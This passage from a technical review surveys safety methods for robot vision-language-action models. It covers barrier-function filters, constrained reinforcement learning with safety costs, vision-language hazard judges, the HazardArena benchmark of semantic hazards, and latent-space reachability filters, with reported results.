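so the clearance may shrink by at most 90% from one action to the next. If the path fails this test, an optimiser finds the smallest change to the chunk that makes it pass, and the model continues refining from the corrected version. If the eighth action would hit a bottle, the optimiser can bend the path from the first action on, and the model can adapt the rest of the chunk to the detour. The method thus looks ahead like model predictive control, but only to the end of the chunk, which is half a second at 20 actions per second.

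On SafeLIBERO, this method avoided collisions in 82.8% of episodes and completed 81.6% of tasks. English and colleagues report 77.9% and 68.1% for AEGIS. The gain was largest on the long tasks, where the completion rate rose from 43.8% to 76.8%. This supports the idea that corrections during generation disturb the model less.

The comparison is not entirely fair, however. English and colleagues took the obstacle positions from the simulator. Their figures for AEGIS match those published by Hu and colleagues, whose version had to find the obstacles in camera images. Some of the improvement may therefore come from knowing the exact obstacle positions. The new method still did worse on one task, avoiding collisions in 46% of episodes compared with 78% for AEGIS. English and colleagues suspect that their simple shapes underestimate the clearance some objects need. Like AEGIS, the method guards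 only the end effector.

Two related methods build constraints into the same process. *Safe Vision Language Action Models via Barrier Enhanced Flow Matching* combines several barriers into one smooth function with a log-sum-exponential formula, usually written

h = −(1/κ)·log Σ exp(−κhᵢ).

The result is always slightly smaller than the smallest hᵢ, so if it stays positive, every hᵢ does too. With gaps of 5 and 6 cm and κ = 100 per metre, h is 4.7 cm. An optimiser can handle this function more easily than the plain minimum, which has a kink wherever two gaps are equal.

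*ActSafeGuard* (2026) scales back each refinement step during both training and operation so that the actions stay within hard limits. The model therefore learns to produce good actions with the limits in place. In tests with π0.5 and another model, Fast-WAM, the actions always satisfied the constraints and task success did not drop. Someone still has to supply the limits, which for an obstacle requires knowing where it is.

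### How much safety depends on perception

Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions of AEGIS mainly to perception errors: wrong identifications, inaccurate positions and ellipsoids that are too small. They add that unguarded parts of the arm also sometimes hit things. Agarwal also ran the filter with the hazard's exact shape and position from the simulator, which makes it possible to separate these causes. The table gives the percentage of episodes with a collision on the static SafeLIBERO tasks.

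| Guarded parts | Hazard located from images | Exact hazard data |
|---|---|---|
| End effector | 31.3% | 21.9% |
| Gripper, wrist and forearm | 25.2% | 14.4% |

Using exact data prevented collisions in about 9 to 11% of episodes, and guarding more of the arm prevented them in another 6 to 8%. Perception is thus a major cause of failure but not the only one. In theory the filter should prevent all collisions, but even with both improvements, one episode in seven still contained one.

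Agarwal lists several ways in which the real filter departs from that theory. The filter doesn't protect the elbow or upper arm, and it only approximates how the wrist and forearm will move. Each command stays in force until the next step, while the proof assumes continuous control. If the quadratic program has no solution, meaning that no safe action is available, the filter lets the model's original action through and the robot has no protection. KNOWS makes an emergency stop in such cases, which is surely the better choice for an arm standing on a table.

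The filter also has to keep track of a hazard that moves. When the hazard moved 30 cm, collisions occurred in 18.4% of episodes with exact data, 22.4% when the filter relied on images throughout, and 30.3% when it located the hazard only at the start.

When the filter repeatedly ran the detector on a stationary hazard, the collision rate was 8.8 percentage points higher than with a single measurement, because the fitted ellipsoid changed shape from one image to the next.

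Small position errors had a limited effect on the filter's performance. In the static tests, the ellipsoid's centre was typically about 2 cm off. The filter kept 92% of its benefit when the ellipsoid was shifted by 2.5 cm, and 73% when it was shifted by 5 cm. But when the hazard itself moved 5 cm away from a fixed estimate, only 28% of the benefit remained.

Choosing the wrong object is a more serious error. In 6 of the 624 episodes with the moving hazard, the vision-language model gave a plausible but incorrect name, and the filter guarded a different object. In such an episode, the barrier condition can hold while the arm knocks over the real hazard. The mistake occurred in only 1% of episodes, and the overall collision rate was the same as with correct names, so an average would not reveal it. The model gave the same wrong phrase each time, so a robot that worked in the same kitchen every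 day might repeat the mistake.

Measurement-robust barrier functions need a known bound on the perception error. A typical error of 2 cm is not a bound, because individual errors can exceed it. No distance margin protects an object that the system has failed to recognise. A large margin also leaves the gripper less room to work. In the tennis ball task, the ball lay 10 cm from the carton, so a margin of 5 cm would have taken up half the space the gripper needed.

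*Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues, 2025) uses recorded data instead of a dynamics model to compute where a robot controlled by a language model could end up. But its guarantee also assumes that the robot instantly senses every obstacle.

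## Training robot foundation models on a safety cost: SafeVLA and its successors

A safety filter needs the positions of obstacles while the robot is moving. A simulator always has these positions, so engineers can use one to train the model itself to avoid accidents, and the trained robot then doesn't need a list of them. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which limits the expected safety cost.

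SafeVLA starts from SPOC, a vision-language-action (VLA) model that had learned household tasks by imitation in simulated homes. SPOC controls a wheeled robot with one arm. It receives an instruction and images from the robot's two cameras, and at each step it picks one of 20 actions, such as driving 20 cm forward or turning by 30 degrees.

### Five kinds of unsafe event

During training, a program checks every step for five kinds of unsafe event:

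- **Corner:** the robot collides in a tight space. The program recognises such a space by comparing how many nearby points the robot can and cannot reach.
- **Blind spot:** the robot hits something that it saw earlier but no longer has in view.
- **Fragile collection:** the robot touches and disturbs an object in a dense group of loose objects.
- **Critical point:** the robot disturbs an unstable object, such as a knife on the edge of a table. To find these objects, the simulator gives everything in the scene a tiny push, notes what moves, and then puts it back.
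- **Dangerous equipment:** the robot touches an object on a list of hazards, such as a saw.

Each event adds 1 to the safety cost, so knocking a knife off a table counts as much as bumping into a door frame. Zhang and colleagues used equal weights because the severity of an accident depends on the setting, and they left severity weights to future work.

The team used 150,000 computer-generated houses and a library of 800,000 3D objects to produce enough accidents for the model to learn from. When the team instead trained the model in simple one-room scenes without the special hazards, its average number of unsafe events per test episode rose from 1.9 to 5.0, and its success rate fell from 86.5% to 64.5%.

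### Training and results

Training uses the Lagrangian method described earlier on a much larger network. In each policy update, the task reward has weight 1/(1 + λ) and the safety cost has weight λ/(1 + λ), where λ is the multiplier. The two would count equally at λ = 1, but λ starts at 0.001, so the model initially trains almost entirely for the task.

The limit was one fifth of the cost reached by FLaRe, which fine-tunes the same starting model by reinforcement learning, but only for task success. In the object-finding task, the limit was about 2.3 unsafe events per episode of up to 600 steps. The cost fell below the limit within about a million training steps, and the success rate kept rising slowly for the rest of the 15 million.

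The table gives the success rate and the average number of unsafe events per episode in houses that were not used in training.

| Model | Find an object | Pick up an object | Find and pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC (starting model) | 43.0% / 13.5 | 86.0% / 10.3 | 14.0% / 14.0 |
| FLaRe | 82.2% / 12.4 | 91.2% / 7.1 | 60.5% / 43.4 |
| FLaRe with a fixed penalty | 75.0% / 4.8 | 91.8% / 7.5 | 45.0% / 18.2 |
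| SafeVLA | 86.5% / 1.9 | 92.8% / 0.4 | 63.7% / 8.1 |

Across the three tasks, SafeVLA had 84% fewer unsafe events than FLaRe and a slightly higher success rate. It also did better than the fixed penalty on every task. In a separate test of several penalty weights, no weight that met the cost limit reached SafeVLA's success rate. SafeVLA still averaged eight unsafe events per episode on the hardest task.

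Corners and blind spots caused 96% of FLaRe's cost, so SafeVLA mostly learned to stop bumping into things. Contact with dangerous equipment was rare for both models, at 0.02 events per episode for FLaRe and 0.065 for SafeVLA. The difference may be due to chance, but it would be easy to miss in the total cost, where thousands of avoided bumps outweigh a rise in a rare and serious event.

### A price that exists only during training

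Tölle and colleagues object that SafeVLA cannot guarantee that a robot will obey a constraint while it is running. Training penalizes the policy for violations, but nothing prevents it from committing one. Hu and colleagues make the same point when they argue for their AEGIS filter.

The objection is correct, and the safeguard is even weaker than "pays a penalty" implies, because the multiplier exists only during training. A deployed robot that knocks over a glass receives no penalty, and its next action comes from the same network as before. The limit also applies only to an average, so two unsafe events in every object-finding episode would satisfy it.

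Zhang and colleagues base their case for SafeVLA's safety on tests in which the trained behaviour carried over to new situations, and they do not claim a guarantee for individual actions. In one test, the instructions and goals were so unfamiliar that every model failed almost every time. FLaRe averaged 71.7 unsafe events per episode, many of them repeated collisions, while SafeVLA averaged 2.2. SafeVLA often explored for a while and then largely stopped moving. This is good evidence that it did not avoid accidents merely by completing its tasks efficiently.

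In a separate set of simulated environments with 81 types of scene, including hospitals, SafeVLA averaged 1.0 unsafe events, compared with 10.5 for FLaRe, at a similar success rate. When the team replaced words in the instructions with synonyms, FLaRe's cost more than tripled to 41.5, but SafeVLA's rose only from 1.9 to 2.5.

Changes in colour, lighting and materials had a larger effect. In the object-finding task, they raised SafeVLA's average cost to between 2.5 and 3.2. This exceeded the limit of 2.3 but was still only about a quarter of FLaRe's cost under normal conditions.

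The SafeVLA team used GPT-4 to look for further unsafe behaviour in recorded runs, which produced five new categories, including hitting walls and getting stuck in doorways. SafeVLA had 0.5 such events per episode, compared with 11.1 for FLaRe. However, the original five checks had already caught at least 95% of the events in each new category, so the test shows little about hazards that the training cost did not cover, such as spilling a hot drink.

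Tölle and colleagues also criticised SafeVLA for relying on simulation for training and testing. The latest version of the SafeVLA paper adds a trial in which a physical two-armed robot picked up an object while avoiding obstacles. The SafeVLA team shows videos of the trial but gives no success or collision rates. A separate program converted the camera images into object positions and passed those to the policy, so the trial also provides little evidence of how well the model can recognise hazards in real images.

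### SafeDojo: practising in a video model

SafeVLA has to cause accidents in a simulator in order to learn from them. *SafeDojo* (2026) replaces most of this experience with a learned video model, which generates the images that a robot's cameras would record if it carried out a given sequence of actions. Training works as follows:

1. The VLA receives a starting image and an instruction, and makes 16 different attempts at the task. It acts in chunks of eight steps.
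2. Before each chunk, a small network called the safety head estimates the probability of hitting an obstacle at each of the eight steps. Its inputs are the video model's internal representation of the scene and the proposed actions.
3. The video model generates the next eight frames, and a classifier judges from each frame whether the task has succeeded.
4. The next chunk starts from the generated images, and so on until the attempt ends.
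5. The update makes attempts with a high reward and a low safety cost more likely.

For the last step, the method compares each attempt with the other 15. It converts rewards and costs into standard deviations above or below the group's average and combines them as

A = A_reward − η · A_cost,

where η is the Lagrange multiplier.

The safety cost of an attempt is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities. Suppose an attempt lasts 240 steps, with a contact probability of 0.9 in eight of them and zero in the rest. Its safety cost is 0.45, which exceeds the budget of 0.2, whereas an average over all 240 steps would be only 0.03. An attempt with a contact probability of 1 in three steps and zero in the rest would have a safety cost of 0.19, which is within the budget.

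The multiplier η had little time to adjust because training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, and at a cost of 0.1, each update lowers η by only 0.005. The starting value therefore mattered almost as much as a fixed penalty weight would, which removes much of the usual advantage of a Lagrangian method. On one task, the robot succeeded without a collision in 58% of episodes when η started at 0.2, but in only 38% when it started at 0.1 and 26% at 0.6.

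SafeDojo trained its safety head and video model on 750 simulated attempts with collisions and 750 without for each group of four tasks. One SafeVLA model trained on the same tasks went through 4,282 unsafe attempts. SafeDojo needs far fewer accidents, but it still needs a simulator to label them.

### A trained cost and a filter on the same tasks

*SafeDojo* compares its method with SafeVLA and AEGIS on SafeLIBERO. All the methods started from the same version of OpenVLA-OFT, which had already learned from collision-free demonstrations. Like SafeDojo, WMPO trains in a video model, but it has no safety cost. The learned methods trained only on level I, where the obstacle is near the target, not on level II, where it blocks the arm's path.

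| Method | Level I: no collision | Level I: tasks completed | Level I: safe success | Level II: no collision | Level II: tasks completed | Level II: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 63.9% | 52.1% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 52.1% | 43.4% |
| AEGIS | 81.5% | 32.4% | 28.5% | 88.5% | 33.1% | 30.5% |
| SafeVLA | 71.3% | 54.3% | 45.0% | 75.9% | 56.5% | 49.5% |
| WMPO | 64.4% | 60.6% | 44.9% | 68.3% | 55.8% | 46.1% |
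| SafeDojo | 72.8% | 64.5% | 53.3% | 73.8% | 57.0% | 49.6% |

AEGIS prevented the most collisions at both levels, as expected of a method that checks every action. But it completed far fewer tasks than the others and had the lowest rate of safe success. SafeDojo had the highest rate of safe success at level I. At level II, its lead over SafeVLA was about one episode in 800, and SafeVLA had fewer collisions.

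SafeDojo's advantage over SafeVLA came mainly from completing more tasks, since about 17% of each method's successful episodes at level I included a collision. SafeDojo also trained a separate policy for each task, which may have helped. WMPO did too, so comparing SafeDojo with WMPO better shows the effect of the safety cost. SafeDojo's share of collision-free episodes was about 8 percentage points higher than WMPO's at level I and 6 points higher at level II.

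The poor completion rate of AEGIS conflicts with the results that Hu and colleagues obtained with π0.5. One likely reason is the different starting model. π0.5 alone had collisions in most episodes, so preventing them let it complete many more tasks, whereas OpenVLA-OFT already avoided collisions in 64% of episodes at level I. A filter's effect on task completion depends heavily on the model it is applied to, so neither result should be treated as typical of filters.

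The same methods also ran on physical Franka arms with a box in the way. Each method had ten trials on each of five tasks. SafeDojo completed the task without touching the box in 35 of 50 trials, SafeVLA in 18 and AEGIS in 8. WoVR, another method that trains in a video model without a safety cost, completed 33 tasks but touched the box in 22 of them. SafeDojo adapted to the real robots using 50 collision-free demonstrations per task and no real accidents. Ten trials per task is few, but the gap between SafeDojo and the others is large, and these are better physical results than SafeVLA's own paper provides.

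None of this shows that the robot meets a safety budget. On the task used to choose η, the predicted cost was 0.10, half the limit, yet the policy collided in 28% of test episodes. *SafeDojo* acknowledges that meeting the budget in the video model does not prove that the robot will satisfy the original constraint. Errors in the generated images can also build up over a long attempt, and the safety head predicts only whether contact occurs, not how hard it is.

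### ShieldVLA: deciding when safety comes first

SafeVLA and SafeDojo combine the task and safety objectives in every update, even when the robot is far from any hazard. In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) argue that this can make a policy overly cautious without eliminating violations. They use ideas from reachability analysis, which finds the states from which a robot can stay safe, to decide what the model should learn in each situation.

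A separate network, the safety critic, estimates the worst safety margin that lies ahead if the robot takes action a and then acts as safely as it can. It learns from the equation

Q(o, a) = (1 − γ) · ℓ(o) + γ · min{ ℓ(o), max over a′ of Q(o′, a′) },

where o is the current observation, o′ the next one, γ the discount factor and ℓ(o) the present margin, which is negative during a violation. Apart from the discount, this is the calculation that reachability methods perform on a grid. The critic learns it from recorded experience instead, so it needs neither a grid nor a dynamics model. For the cart that is 0.3 m from the wall at 2 m/s, ℓ is still positive, but Q should be negative.

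If the critic's Q is then above a threshold δ, the model trains only for the task, with no safety penalty. Otherwise, it trains only to shift its action in the direction that raises Q.

The filter on Fisac and colleagues' quadrotor switched in a similar way, but it changed the drone's commands in flight, whereas ShieldVLA changes only what the network learns. After training, the robot runs without the critic. The method therefore uses the constraint approach's definition of safety without the component that enforces it.

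Tayal and Nambi acknowledge that the method cannot offer a formal guarantee. They prove that repeated updates converge to a single solution if the critic stores an exact value for every state and action, but the proof does not cover a neural network trained on limited data. The network can learn the edge of the safe set only in places the robot has visited.

Discounting adds another error. Suppose a collision is unavoidable and the margin falls from 0.5 to 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1 m over three steps. With γ = 0.9, the exact values are 0.01, −0.04, −0.08 and −0.1. The value is still positive three steps before the collision, so with a switch at zero, the model would continue training for the task. A discount factor closer to 1 or a larger threshold δ reduces this problem. On a simulated car, raising δ from 0 to 0.15 cut the average safety cost from 4.24 to 0.08 and left the success rate almost unchanged.

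The table compares ShieldVLA with SafeVLA in five simulated environments. Here "safe success" means reaching the goal without any violation.

| Environment | SafeVLA: safe success / cost | ShieldVLA: safe success / cost |
|---|---|---|
| Car among obstacles, seen from above | 22% / 2.7 | 32% / 1.3 |
| Small wheeled robot | 34% / 14.6 | 54% / 6.9 |
| SafeVLA's object-finding task | 59% / 1.8 | 68% / 1.4 |
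| SafeVLA's find-and-pick-up task | 34% / 9.0 | 49% / 5.5 |
| Arm reaching past a cylinder | 34% / 13.4 | 45% / 3.5 |

ShieldVLA did better on both measures in every environment. Tayal and Nambi report an average cost reduction of 57%, although weighting the environments in their table equally gives about 47%. Under the stricter definition of success, SafeVLA found the object without a single violation in only 59% of episodes in these tests, which qualifies its earlier results.

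On the small wheeled robot, the ShieldVLA team kept the critic but replaced the switch with an ordinary Lagrangian penalty. The safety cost was 7.8, not much higher than with the switch, but the safe success rate fell from 54% to 33%. Since SafeVLA's cost was 14.6, most of the reduction seems to come from the critic's estimate of future danger. The switch mainly helps the robot complete its tasks. This comparison covers only one environment, and no test of ShieldVLA used a physical robot.

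### Safety costs from vision-language models

ShieldVLA needs a safety margin for every camera image. To obtain it, Tayal and Nambi prompted the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B with questions about each image. For the wheeled robot, these included how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room there is to manoeuvre. Each answer is a number from 0 to 1, and a weighted sum of the answers gives a danger score. A simple statistical model, trained on one label per episode that records whether anything unsafe happened, then converts the score into a margin. Every image from an unsafe episode therefore counts as unsafe, including those from long before the accident.

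Labeling images this way takes little effort, but the scores were poor predictors of contact. The team measured how often the model ranked an image from shortly before contact as more dangerous than a safe one. The 8-billion-parameter model was right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding two questions proposed by a larger model raised this to 61%.

The vision-language scores often helped robots reach their goals but did not consistently make them safer. Replacing the scores with a plain collision signal cut the wheeled robot's cost from 6.9 to 2.8, but its safe success also fell, from 54% to 31%. Cost and safe success both fell on the arm as well. On the find-and-pick-up task, the plain signal raised both safe success, from 49% to 60%, and cost, from 5.5 to 7.1.

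Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, tested directly whether such a signal can anticipate accidents. They used a small policy that drove a simulated car and received numbers instead of images as input. CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a sentence, compared views of the car with descriptions of safe and dangerous situations. A good match with the safe descriptions added a bonus to the reward. Tetteh and Fleming included the average match with the dangerous descriptions when updating the Lagrange multiplier.

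The share of episodes with more than four times the permitted cost fell from 31.6% to 19.4% in the hardest of three traffic settings but rose from 14.0% to 32.7% in the easiest. It showed no clear change in the middle setting or in a different simulator.

A check of up to 40 steps before each collision on a simulated race track found no rise in any CLIP signal, and so no advance warning. The signal also had a negligible effect on the multiplier. Even a good warning would have lost its timing there, because the multiplier is updated using an average over a whole round of training. The improvement in heavy traffic must therefore have come from something else, probably the reward bonus. Some of it may reflect less driving, since 28.6% of the heavy-traffic episodes with CLIP had no safety cost but almost no reward either, compared with 5.2% without it.

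SafeDojo's safety head recognised danger much better than CLIP did. In held-out tests, it ranked steps with contact above steps without contact 91 to 97% of the time. This test was easier than CLIP's because it could include contact that had already begun, but the head had also been trained on labelled collisions involving the same robot and tasks. CLIP had no such training, and its general ability to match pictures with sentences seems to be a poor substitute.

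## Hazards that depend on meaning: HazardArena

SafeVLA, AEGIS and their successors mostly try to prevent collisions. A robot can avoid every collision and still do harm, for instance by handing a baby a knife with the same motion it would use for a toy. Avoiding such hazards is known as semantic safety, because the danger comes from what the objects are and what people use them for. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, describe it as respecting common-sense constraints, such as not leaving a blanket on a space heater and not serving peanuts to someone allergic to them.

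A barrier function needs a set of unsafe states. If the state contains only positions and speeds, it is the same for the knife and the toy, so no such set can separate them. The designer has to add the identity of every object to the state and then list the dangerous combinations. With 100 household objects and 12 spatial relationships, such as "above" or "inside", there are 100 × 99 × 12 = 118,800 combinations to judge. The danger of many combinations also depends on facts other than position, such as whether the stove is hot. Sinha and colleagues consider a complete list infeasible.

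A safety cost is no easier to write. A cost for touching a knife would discourage a robot from slicing bread as much as from handing the knife to a baby. The harm may also come long after the mistake. A power bank left on a cold stove does no damage until somebody turns the stove on. Dropping a wedding ring in the rubbish bin involves no dangerous force or heat, so costs based on forces, distances and temperatures, like most of those in ForesightSafety-VLA, would be zero when the robot let go.

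### Paired safe and dangerous scenes

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 51 such hazards in simulated homes and offices. The hazards involve food, property, chemicals, privacy, fire, personal injury and electricity.

The HazardArena benchmark pairs each dangerous scene with safe ones that have a matching layout and require the same kind of movement. In one pair, the robot places a power bank either on a tray or on a cooktop. The pairing is meant to show whether a robot that fails at a dangerous task, such as pushing a fork into a power socket, recognised the danger or lacked the skill.

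The benchmark also records how far the robot gets. It counts an attempt when the gripper comes within 10 cm of the relevant object, and a commitment when the gripper or the object reaches a position where the harm is imminent, such as the space just above a glass. A dangerous task is complete when the simulated harm has occurred.

The team fine-tuned four VLAs on 1,000 demonstrations of ten safe tasks, without any dangerous instructions. The table gives averages over the ten pairs at the end of training.

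| Model | Safe task completed | Dangerous task completed | Dangerous task, commitment reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7% | 6% | 13% |
| VLA-Adapter | 25% | 22% | 44% |
| NORA | 28% | 23% | 50% |
| π0 | 36% | 33% | 61% |

The models completed the dangerous tasks almost as often as the safe ones, and both rates rose together during training. In one dangerous task, the robot puts something harmful, such as a battery, into a drinking glass. The completion rate for this task rose between an early and the final version of each model, from 0% to 34% for π0, from 2% to 27% for NORA, from 1% to 18% for VLA-Adapter and from 0% to 5% for OpenVLA-OFT.

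Chen and colleagues call this "hazard amplification". The models probably learned a movement and applied it to whatever object the instruction named, rather than learning to favor dangerous actions. The early versions were harmless only because they could do so little, like the cart that never moves. The demonstrations also gave the models no examples of a robot declining an instruction.

Completion rates alone don't show all of the danger. NORA pushed a metal utensil into a socket slightly less often than VLA-Adapter (34% vs. 36%), but it reached the point of commitment much more often (62% vs. 46%).

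### A vision-language judge

One remedy the team tested leaves the VLA unchanged and adds a judge, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-32B. The judge receives the instruction, a camera image and a short description of the planned movement, such as "pour". At the start of the task, and about every 20 steps after that, it checks whether the robot may proceed. If the answer is no, the robot holds still.

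The judge caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard, 93% of the hazards to people, and about three quarters of those involving food or chemicals. It caught none of the hazards to property. When the robot was about to throw away valuables, the judge rated the risk at 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and allowed the action. It also stopped a third of the harmless tasks in the fire category.

Without the camera image, the judge caught more hazards (92% instead of 83%) but raised more false alarms (25% instead of 14%). With only the image, it caught 24% of hazards. The judge therefore relied heavily on the wording of the instruction, and it would probably do worse with a request like "put that in there", which names no objects.

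In a similar test, *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had two foundation models for robots judge from a still image and an instruction whether an action was safe. RoboBrain2.0 rejected 80% of openly malicious instructions, 40% of those that required it to predict a physical hazard, and 20% of those with a subtler trap. RynnBrain-CoP rejected 56%, 72% and 36% respectively. No robot moved in this test, so the figures are not comparable with HazardArena's completion rates. The score also covers only dangerous instructions, so a model that refused everything would get 100%.

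The rest of LIBERO-Safety tests physical hazards, where additional safe demonstrations may have helped a little. When π0.5 had to avoid unfamiliar objects in a simulated human hand, it collided in 12.7% of episodes with 50 collision-free demonstrations per task and in 10.0% with 500.

### Demonstrations of refusing

The other remedy in HazardArena changes the training data. The team used software to generate examples in which the arm receives a dangerous instruction, approaches the objects, and returns to its resting position before the point of commitment. They mixed these with an equal number of safe demonstrations.

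After this training, π0 completed 4% of the dangerous tasks instead of 33%, and reached commitment in 6% instead of 61%. Its success on safe tasks stayed at 36%. VLA-Adapter improved by a similar amount. The remaining failures were concentrated in pairs of tasks that look and sound alike, such as handing a baby a safe or a dangerous object. Chen and colleagues infer that the models had learned surface patterns instead of recognising danger. The refusals used in training came from the same kinds of scenario as the tests, so the result doesn't show that the models would refuse unfamiliar kinds of hazard.

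The team then ran π0 on a physical Franka arm, with 100 trials per instruction. A soft mannequin stood in for the baby, the power strip was unplugged and the cigarette was unlit. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Task | Safe demonstrations only: safe / dangerous | With refusals: safe / dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Hand an object to a baby | 89 / 82 | 83 / 0 |
| Insert an object into an outlet | 33 / 25 | 33 / 1 |
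| Discard a cigarette | 37 / 33 | 55 / 0 |
| Mix cleaning products | 29 / 17 | 31 / 1 |
| Discard valuables | 42 / 41 | 35 / 0 |
| Average | 46.0 / 39.6 | 47.4 / 0.4 |

These figures count only completed hazards, so they leave out any dangerous action the robot began but failed to finish. But success on the safe tasks hardly changed, so a loss of skill is unlikely to explain such a large drop. The baby task was one of the main remaining failures in simulation, but its failures disappeared on the physical arm, perhaps because the physical scenes were easier to tell apart.

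### Constraints proposed by a language model

A refusal stops the task altogether, whereas a constraint can let the robot finish it in another way, for instance by carrying a cup of water around a laptop instead of over it. In 2025, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, used a language model to propose such constraints and a control barrier function to enforce them:

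1. Software combines 50 to 200 camera images with depth measurements into a three-dimensional map and labels each object.
2. The language model GPT-4o considers the object in the gripper together with each object in the scene. It decides which spatial relationships are unsafe, whether the arm should approach with caution, and whether the gripper may rotate.
3. Each unsafe relationship becomes a region. For "water above laptop", the software stretches the laptop's shape upwards beyond the robot's reach and fits a smooth surface around it. A function g equals 1 on this surface and is larger outside, so the barrier function is h = g − 1.
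4. A quadratic program like the one for cruise control corrects the commanded joint speeds 45 times a second.

Caution lowers the limit on how fast h may shrink. In one demonstration, the ordinary condition was ḣ ≥ −h² and the cautious one was ḣ ≥ −¼h², so at any given h, the cautious condition let the arm approach the boundary only a quarter as fast.

The team tested the filter on a Franka arm that a person steered remotely, in 40 runs with different objects and scenes. In a scene with a cup of water near a laptop and books, the arm violated a constraint in 59% of time steps without a filter and in 42% with a collision-only filter. With the semantic filter, it violated no constraints in any run.

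This perfect score measures how well the constraints were enforced, because the language model's own proposals defined what counted as a violation. In a separate test with more than 50 known constraints, GPT-4o found 99% of them, but only 60% of the constraints it proposed were correct. The others restrict the robot needlessly, which is better than missing a real hazard. The team had adjusted the prompt on this dataset, so the accuracy may be lower in new scenes.

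The barrier still guarantees that a gripper that starts outside the fitted regions never enters them, provided that the map is accurate, nothing else in the scene moves, the quadratic program has a solution and the arm follows its speed commands. The guarantee doesn't cover the object labels or the language model's list. It also doesn't ensure that the cup stays upright, because Brunke and colleagues made the rotation limit a penalty in the objective to reduce the risk that the program would have no solution.

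### Safe sets that a person can change

Some constraints depend on the preferences of whoever is in the room. In *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, Santos, Li and colleagues (2025) let a person add no-go areas while a wheeled robot is moving, such as an area surrounded by caution tape. A vision-language model draws a rectangle around the area in the camera image, and the system uses depth measurements to project it onto the floor. The system then adds the area to the unsafe region and recalculates the reachability value function, starting from the previous solution to save time.

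The robot's planner used path integral control, like the rally car, with a high penalty for entering an obstacle, which allowed a comparison between a penalty and a filter for the same area. With the penalty alone, the simulated robot collided in a home gym, and in a hallway it drove over a rug it was supposed to avoid. With the filter, it stayed within the limits in both places. A physical robot also collided when it had only the penalty, while the filter kept it out of the taped area and let it reach its goal. These results favour the filter, but they cover only a few scenes, and the planner's model ignored disturbances that the filter allowed for.

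Vague instructions caused errors in the size of the inferred area. In the gym, the area was 0.83 times the true size when the person mentioned the "floormat and weights", and four times too large when the person said "exercise station". Updating the filter took 3 seconds in one test. When an instruction came too late, the robot was already inside the forbidden area, and the filter could only steer it out as fast as possible.

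Reachability still guarantees that the robot stays out of the marked area if the motion model and the bound on disturbances are correct. This protection begins only when the update is complete and the robot is in the new safe set. It also doesn't ensure that the rectangle covers what the person meant.

### Reachability in a learned representation

A spill is hard to describe as a region of space. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) replaced positions and speeds with the latent state of a world model. A world model is a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers z, the latent state, and predicts how z will change after an action.

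A classifier trained on images labelled "failure" or "no failure" supplies the safety margin. The method then learns the reachability value V much as ShieldVLA's critic does, but takes the next state from the world model's predictions instead of recorded experience. The filter takes over when the predicted V falls below a threshold.

In a simulated test, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. It could touch and tilt the red blocks, so a rule against contact would have been too strict. In one recorded sequence, V indicated that the fall was inevitable 14 steps before the blocks had fallen. The table shows the results of 50 runs per method. All methods started from the same policy, trained with a penalty for knocking blocks over. The risk filter is based on a constrained Markov decision process and intervenes when the estimated risk of a violation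 exceeds a limit.

| Method | Lifted safely | Knocked a block over | Not finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk filter, limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk filter, limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent reachability filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The reachability filter had the best results, but it beat the risk filter with the looser limit by only a few runs. It also avoided the sharp drop in completed tasks that came with the stricter limit.

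A physical Franka arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings, including 150 in which sweets spilled. The team deliberately used a bad policy, trained on demonstrations with a bag sealed on the inside so that they never showed a spill. The policy spilled sweets in 73% of runs without the filter and 26% with it. In three of the four failures with the filter, only one sweet fell out. The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, probably because the stiffer bags moved differently.

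Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the value function can all be wrong. Even with a perfect value function, the robot would be safe only in the world as the model represents it.

Later work addresses some of these errors. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) treats unfamiliar predictions as potential failures, but doesn't guarantee against failure. *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares predicted latent states with those inferred from new images and uses the lowest safety value within the range of observed errors.

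A statistical guarantee is possible under narrower conditions. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) sets the filter's threshold using unsafe actions held out of training. The filter then accepts a new unsafe action with probability at most δ, if that action comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones. For δ = 5%, the method needs at least 19 held-out actions. The bound applies to each decision separately, so the risk over a whole run can be higher.

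Changing the filter's threshold cannot recover information that the world model has discarded. If a full cup and an empty one produce the same latent state, the filter must treat them alike, and a cautious filter will stop the robot from tilting either. Mootz and colleagues reduced this problem in a navigation task by training a separate image encoder on safety labels. At the same δ, the resulting filter blocked fewer safe actions than the two alternatives and let the robot reach more goals.

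### Where the safeguards should go

Sinha and colleagues argue that safety should shape a robot's training data, model, training, uncertainty estimates, operating safeguards and hardware from the start, rather than being added once the robot is capable. Hardware matters because a robot without a sense of smell, for example, cannot tell that milk has gone off before serving it. The refusal experiment in HazardArena supports their point about data, since adding examples of what not to do had a large effect.

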